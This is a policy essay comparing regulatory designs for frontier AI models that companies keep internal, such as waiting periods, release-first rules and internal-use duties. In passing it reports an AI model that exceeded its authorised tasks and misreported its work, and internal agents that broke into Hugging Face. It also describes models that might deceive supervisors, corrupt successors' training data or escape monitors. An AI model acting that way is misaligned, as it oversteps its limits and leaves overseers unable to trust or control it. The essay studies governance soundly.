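An evaluator inside a company can learn things that public use would not reveal. People can't tell from using Claude how much it speeds up Anthropic's research, or whether faster models come from better methods or more computing power. METR could investigate both questions because it had Anthropic's training records and could interview its researchers. It could also study models that nobody outside the company had used.

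Internal use may also reveal problems that short tests miss. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that a developer may assess a model's goals better by putting it to work inside the company, though it favors starting in lower-stakes settings. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through weeks of real research and see how it behaves when an experiment fails or a rule gets in its way.

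McCandlish argues that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture. He distinguishes METR's assessment from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised as part of its commitment to slow development. ETV Bharat reports that Amodei named METR as suitable for that role and that OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported evaluators with employee-like access. Permanent evaluators could follow changes as they happen, whereas METR's assessment covered eleven weeks, and METR's staff described the information they received as relatively narrow.

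Giving a few evaluators deep access doesn't replace release as a source of information. Like selected partners, they can't test a model as broadly as the public can, and they depend on an agreement with the company they assess. If a developer withholds its best models but admits embedded evaluators, the evaluators may understand how it uses them internally better than any outsider does today, but everyone else will learn only what the agreement lets the evaluators publish.

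## Rules that do not wait for release

Lawmakers can reduce the reward for withholding a model by applying duties before release, so that a company can't avoid them by keeping the model in-house, or by making release itself easier. Five designs take one approach or the other:

- duties that begin when a company trains a model or starts using it internally
- duties that depend on the company's size or spending, whatever it does with a particular model
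- a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to develop its successors
- a release-first rule, under which a company must release a model before using it for AI research
- a quicker and lighter review at release

Whichever design lawmakers choose, someone must be able to check compliance, companies will test how much the rules allow, and outsiders may misuse the models they can access.

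### Duties at training and internal use

A company can't avoid a duty by withholding a model if the duty applies from the first day of internal use, as some duties in the EU and the American states already do. But it can still avoid any duty that applies only at release. If a law requires a risk assessment before internal use but lets officials block only a public release, a company that keeps its model internal must write the assessment but avoids the block. The power to stop internal use therefore matters more than an extra report, and Anthropic's proposals moved toward such a power during 2026.

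Anthropic (2026) asked governments, in its June *Advanced AI Framework*, to require large developers to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A developer would publish a system card when it offered a materially more capable model for general access. It would also publish a report on its overall risks at least every six months, which an independent evaluator would review.

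Anthropic offered several options for blocking dangerous models. An agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding that the developer's models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Under OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, an evaluator could not block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

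Anthropic's June proposal placed only light requirements on internal use. A developer's six-monthly report would cover any internal model substantially riskier than those it served to outsiders, so staff could use such a model for months before the developer had to report on it. The proposal required a system card only when a model became generally accessible, so a developer could share a model with partners without publishing one. Anthropic would probably not have had to publish a system card for Claude Mythos Preview under its own proposal. California's SB 53 is stricter because one outside customer is enough to trigger its requirement.

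In September, Amodei called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as part of a deal with China that would also require testing before release, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. In November, his principles for American legislation extended risk assessment and officials' blocking powers to training and internal use. Officials could act if a model posed unacceptable risks or if its safeguards fell short of the standard for its capability level, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei presents this as an extension of Anthropic's earlier advocacy, which he describes as concerning "commercially released models".

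It is less certain that Anthropic will fight for such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, told his followers that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill (Common Dreams, 2026). That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei says he will make the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation, though he says he would love to be wrong.

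The main weakness of duties on internal use is that compliance is hard to check. Officials would need auditors or embedded evaluators inside the company to know when staff start using a model. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but can't think of a way to specify one that a reluctant company would find hard to game. Assessments made before training are also difficult because the company has to predict what the model will be able to do.

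Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to any system that judges models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so companies might carry on as before, but with official approval. This is a good argument against relying on approval alone, but a weaker one against the duty to assess and disclose, which can produce useful evidence even when nobody can confidently judge how dangerous a model is.

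Companies could also describe early internal use as testing, so a rule triggered by internal use works better if the trigger is an observable step, such as giving the model access to the company's code or letting more than a set number of employees use it.

Rules on internal use do little to stop outsiders from misusing a model after its release, so lawmakers would still want some checks at release. A company could avoid those checks by withholding the model, but it should gain little by doing so, because the tests done for internal use also cover much of the work required for release.

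### Duties attached to the company

A law can also regulate companies based on features of the company rather than of its individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, proposes rules for any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a threshold. American law often regulates companies this way where risky products change quickly, as in finance and insurance.

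Much of their argument is that thresholds based on training compute are weak. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At about that time, OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which both use computing power to reason before they answer. o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

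The amount of training compute is also open to dispute. A regulator has to decide whether a model's total includes the compute another model used to generate its training data, and the compute used in failed training runs that the company restarted from an earlier copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit such questions to keep their models just below a threshold.

In one of their examples, a company uses a large internal model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design while staying below the threshold. The new model could be more capable than the first and still fall outside the law. A rule based on the company's spending would apply to both models, whether or not the company released either.

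Company-based coverage removes the advantage of withholding a model only if the company's duties don't depend on release. SB 53, for example, uses revenue to identify large developers but still ties its transparency report to deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the duties, too, to focus more on the company's activities than on a particular model's properties. Their examples are handling secret algorithms and monitoring for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems, which a company does every day regardless of its release schedule.

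A regulator can check a company's spending in its accounts more easily than it can reconstruct a training run. But the accounts won't list the company's models, so the regulator also needs the right to ask about them.

Companies would then have a reason to dispute what counts as spending on AI research and whose spending it is. A developer might move some research to a separate firm, or accept free computing capacity from an investor instead of buying it. To address this, the law could count affiliates' spending together and value donated computing at its market price.

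Anthropic's June framework combines a computing threshold with a financial one. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Unlike the state laws' revenue test, the spending test would cover a start-up that spends heavily on research but sells nothing. But the computing test would still exempt a company that had found a way to train with far less computation.

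A purely company-based rule does worst against misuse by outsiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If a small firm later produces a dangerous model for $50 million and puts it online, a rule with a $1 billion spending threshold won't cover the firm, so lawmakers would also need some rule about the model.

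### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Amodei proposes that a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next generation. This use of a model contributes most to rapid, unchecked progress. The wait, which an agency could extend, would give people time to study the new model before it was used to improve others.

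Anthropic is trying a much shorter version on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt if the company has established that the model is safe to use internally. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* in The Straits Times, Anthropic may lengthen the period, and Amodei thinks even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

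Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods would still allow progress to accelerate dramatically. A simple calculation supports this, at least for the 14-day period. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves the newest model 106 days, or 88% of the time, to work on its successor. A 60-day wait leaves half the time, and a 90-day wait leaves a quarter. The company can keep using the previous model during the wait, so research slows by less than the share of time lost.

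A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. If new models arrived every 60 days, a 60-day wait would prevent each one from helping to build the next. The AI Futures Project has floated a much stricter rule, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months ago could assist with AI research. If new models arrived every 120 days, researchers would be using one two or three models behind the newest.

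A company can't avoid the wait by withholding its model, because the wait applies whether or not the model is released. The wait also makes release somewhat more attractive in the first weeks. The company can't use the computing power it set aside for the new model on capability research, so it might as well use it to serve customers. This effect ends after 60 or 90 days. The company can then use the model internally for as long as it likes and still avoid any duties that begin at release.

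Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it keeps to the 14 days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed design. The developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change) of each snapshot. For a set period afterwards, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90, staff could use the snapshot only for safety testing. This is broader than Amodei's proposal because it would stop nearly all internal use, including ordinary office work.

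The hash proves that particular weights existed on the day the developer filed it, but it can't show what staff did with them afterward. An auditor would also need records of the jobs that ran on the company's computers, and a way to check that the records were complete. Embedded evaluators could help with that.

The exemption for safety work creates the most obvious boundary problem. Suppose engineers ask a new model to find out why training runs sometimes become unstable. They could call this safety research, since unstable training can produce unpredictable behaviour, but a solution would also make the next model cheaper to train. Better monitoring also serves both safety and development, because a company that can supervise its agents more closely can give them more work.

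Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself where this line falls. An outside evaluator could approve exempt projects in advance, which would at least stop a company from relabelling work afterwards. A stricter rule could bar the staff who train the next model from seeing the results until the wait ended. But that would partly defeat the purpose, since those staff are the people who most need to know about safety problems.

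Companies might also present a new model as an update. In annawang's design, a whole model family becomes covered once any snapshot is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Because snapshots are compared with that model rather than with the previous snapshot, a company couldn't avoid coverage by making many small improvements. Developers could keep training a snapshot during its wait. annawang rejects a ban on this because developers would then set aside fewer snapshots for testing.

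The wait has little direct effect on misuse by outsiders. It gives testers more time to find a dangerous ability before the company sells the model. But neither Amodei's waiting period nor Anthropic's applies to customers, so a company could release the model on the first day of the wait.

A company that waits is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's, OpenAI called for common industry standards so that careful companies would not fall behind, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* A law could set such standards, at least for American developers.

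### Release before research

Patel likes Amodei's waiting period but would amend it so that a company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use the model for at least 90 days. Developers could take time to build safeguards before release, and the released version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. In his example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for its own AI research unless Fable was also available to the public.

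About a week earlier, Brinton had proposed a simpler version in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*. His rule would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Using a METR chart, he calculated that between late February and late September, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 index points ahead of its best public one. At the two rates of progress Anthropic estimated for its models in the spring, 15.5 and 28.8 points a year, that lead is roughly two to four months. Brinton accepts that his rule would not slow progress enough on its own.

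The argument has four premises:

1. More is at stake when a company uses a model to build its successor than when the public uses it.
2. The safeguards that make a model fit for the public are among those a company needs before it can trust the model with AI research.
3. A company that can't make a model safe enough for the public therefore can't make it safe enough for AI research.
4. Release gives outsiders evidence about the model and limits the company's lead, which private testing doesn't do.

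Therefore, a company should release a model before using it for AI research.

Patel defends the first premise by arguing that a model with bad aims could corrupt its successor's training data or leave weaknesses in the barriers meant to contain it. The successor could do everything the first model can, and more. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) restates the point as advice to take the lower-stakes risk first.

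Higher stakes don't always mean higher risk, though, because the worse outcome may be less likely. Suppose release has a 1-in-100 chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, for an expected harm of 10, while research use could cause 50,000 units. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm of research use is 5, so release is more dangerous. At 1 in 1,000, the expected harm of research use rises to 50. Patel's argument depends on a probability closer to 1 in 1,000, but nobody has measured the actual probability.

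A more basic objection to the second premise is that misuse by strangers and misbehaviour by the model are different dangers, and developers need partly different safeguards against them. A model might be able to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, yet have no bad aims. Releasing it would be dangerous because one determined user might get around its safeguards. It could still be reasonably safe for the company's engineers to use, because they are few, identifiable and unlikely to ask for a pathogen.

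Conversely, a model might behave well in millions of short customer conversations, then deceive its supervisors when it has weeks to work on a training system and wide access to company files. Passing the test for release is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safe research use.

Patel replies that both uses depend on monitoring. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a rogue group of agents in the company's data centre. The two kinds of monitoring do overlap, since OpenAI says the guardrails for its public products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face. But a filter trained to recognise questions about pathogens won't detect an agent quietly altering training data, so a company could be good at one kind of monitoring and poor at the other.

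The third premise therefore holds for only some of the reasons to withhold a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authorised tasks and misreported its work. Those faults would be at least as worrying in a model doing AI research, so Patel's conclusion fits that case well. It fits Mythos Preview less well, because Anthropic was mainly concerned about what other people might do with the model. Anthropic has accepted part of the general point. It told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

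Even if the first three premises are true, they show only that a model should *meet the standard* for release before a company uses it for research. An independent evaluator could certify that the model meets that standard without the company releasing anything. The case for actual release depends on the fourth premise. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes, defends that premise most fully.

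### The case for early release, and the reply

The post describes AI development as a loop in which a company uses one model internally to build a more capable one, releases the new model, and uses it to build the next. By the time a model capable of seizing power is due for release, its predecessor has already shaped its aims, and officials would probably be too late to block it. The model might pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people deciding what to do with it, or escape. Companies and governments in a race would also want to use such a powerful model.

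On this view, the public needs to see capable models while there is still time to respond. Release spreads power among more people, lets outside researchers study the models, and gives defenders the tools that attackers will eventually have. A position close to Patel's had already appeared in a footnote to the post by the middle of 2026. According to that footnote, the best policy for models that can automate all or nearly all AI research would be to release them before using them for that research.

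An obvious objection to early release is that it spreads dangerous abilities. Rivals can use the model for their own research or copy it through distillation, which the post calls "plausibly the biggest downside". It suggests that safeguards against research use could limit the damage. On misuse, it judges that delaying release is helpful in the near term, uncertain over roughly one to five years and probably harmful after that. Attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in computer security, but a model can refuse dangerous requests in biology with less hindrance to defenders.

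Claude Mythos is a hard case for early release. The post tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That may be correct, but a model can do serious damage without causing a global catastrophe. If Anthropic had released the model in February, attackers could have used it to search for the flaws that Anthropic's partners later found, before anyone had begun to fix them.

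The post makes a stronger case about later models. A few months' head start for defenders is worth less if a company spends those months building something far more powerful in secret. For a model that is good at AI research but adds little to what criminals can already do, early release looks better than letting only the company use it for a long time.

The post also raises the concern that holding companies liable for substantial harm might delay release without affecting internal use, which "doesn't cause direct harm". That claim was undermined a few weeks later, when OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face. Liability for that kind of accident would give a company a reason to be careful before release as well as after it.

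A release-first rule removes more of the benefit of withholding a model than the other designs do, because a company that kept its model internal would lose the research use that makes withholding attractive. The company could still use the model for other work, such as writing code for its products, unless the law covered that too.

The rule could also push a company to release a model too soon. Every week spent on better safeguards would delay its research as well as its sales. A developer that thought it was close to a major breakthrough might accept weak safeguards to start the 90-day clock. Misuse by outsiders could rise because more models would become public and some would be released with less preparation. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by keeping the power to block unsafe releases, but a blocked model would then be unavailable for research too, and the company would have a strong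 reason to fight each decision.

Anyone can check when a model became public, but it is much harder to check that staff didn't use it for research before then. Checking for earlier use requires the same logs and evaluators under a release-first rule as under a waiting period.

Much would then depend on what counts as "release." A company might offer the model at a very high price, limit each customer to a few requests a day, or add so many restrictions that the public learned little. The restrictions Patel allows raise this problem too. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, so testing one reveals something about the other. But if the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, customers can't observe the model doing the work that most concerns him.

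### A quicker and lighter review at release

Regulators could instead make release less of a burden. Delay usually hurts a developer far more than paperwork does, so shortening the review would help more than simplifying the forms. Reviewers could start by examining late snapshots of the model during training, then check only what had changed in the final version. They could also accept a developer's system card in place of a separate report, as California does, and commit to a firm deadline.

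Faster review reduces the gain from withholding a model but can't remove it, because release still carries some burden and the rule still doesn't cover internal use. It would change the decision of a developer that was nearly indifferent between releasing and withholding, but one that wanted to keep a research tool from its rivals would still withhold the model, however fast the review.

Compliance is easy to check because the company has to come forward before it sells the model. The boundary problem is that the model can change after review. A company could submit an early snapshot and improve it substantially before launch, or launch a modest version and upgrade it a month later. Reviewers could compare hashes of the reviewed and released versions, and repeat the most important tests whenever capability has risen by more than a set amount.

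A lighter review may let more dangerous models reach the public. Under the earlier invented figures for external and internal harm, each withheld model adds a net 5 units of harm. Suppose a strict review lowers the harm from each released model by 3 units, while a light review lowers it by only 2 but leads companies to withhold just 2% of their models.

The light review then reduces average harm by about 1.9 units per model. The strict review reduces it by 2.2 if companies withhold 10% of their models, but by only 1.0 if they withhold 25%. The two are equal when the strict review leads companies to withhold about 14%. On these figures, a regulator should prefer the light review only if it has good reason to expect more withholding than that, and no documented case yet supports that expectation.

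### One model under each design

Suppose a large American developer finishes a model on day 0 and wants to use it for research on its successor from day 1. It needs 40 days to build safeguards for the public, and a 30-day government review follows. The developer can then release the model on day 70 at the earliest.

| Design | Research on the successor can start | Earliest release | If the company never releases the model |
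|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use duties | Day 1, if the risk assessment is ready and officials don't object | Day 70 | Research continues under the same duties |
| Company-based duties | Day 1 | Day 70 | Research continues, and the company's regular reports cover the model |
| 60-day waiting period | Day 60 | Day 70 | Research still starts on day 60 |
| Release-first rule, with 90 days of public use | Day 160 | Day 70 | Research never starts |
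| Lighter review, finished while the company builds safeguards | Day 1 | Day 40 | Research continues, and the company avoids the review |

Under internal-use or company-based duties, the company can use the model for research for 69 days before the public sees it. The duties may make that period safer, but they don't shorten it unless officials intervene. The 60-day wait leaves 10 days of such research, the lighter review leaves 39, and Anthropic's 14-day version of the wait would leave 56.

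The release-first rule leaves none, but it delays the company's research by more than five months. Brinton's version omits Patel's 90 days of public use, so research could start on day 70. The difference matters to a company whose competitors abroad don't follow the rule.

An updated version would complicate the timetable. Suppose the company finishes an improved snapshot on day 50. Under annawang's design with a 60-day period, staff could use the original from day 60 but the improved one only from day 110. Under a rule that counted the two as a single model, staff could use both from day 60. The company would then have a reason to file an early snapshot and make its largest improvements during the wait.

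Lawmakers could also combine the 60-day wait with the lighter review. The company could then release the model on day 40, and customers would have it for 20 days before the company's own researchers could use it on the successor. No law would force the company to release a model it considered dangerous. It could withhold the model and start using it for research on day 60, so officials would need internal-use duties to learn what it did after that. If the model were unusually good at hacking, release on day 40 would give software makers 30 fewer days to repair their products than they would have under the stricter review.
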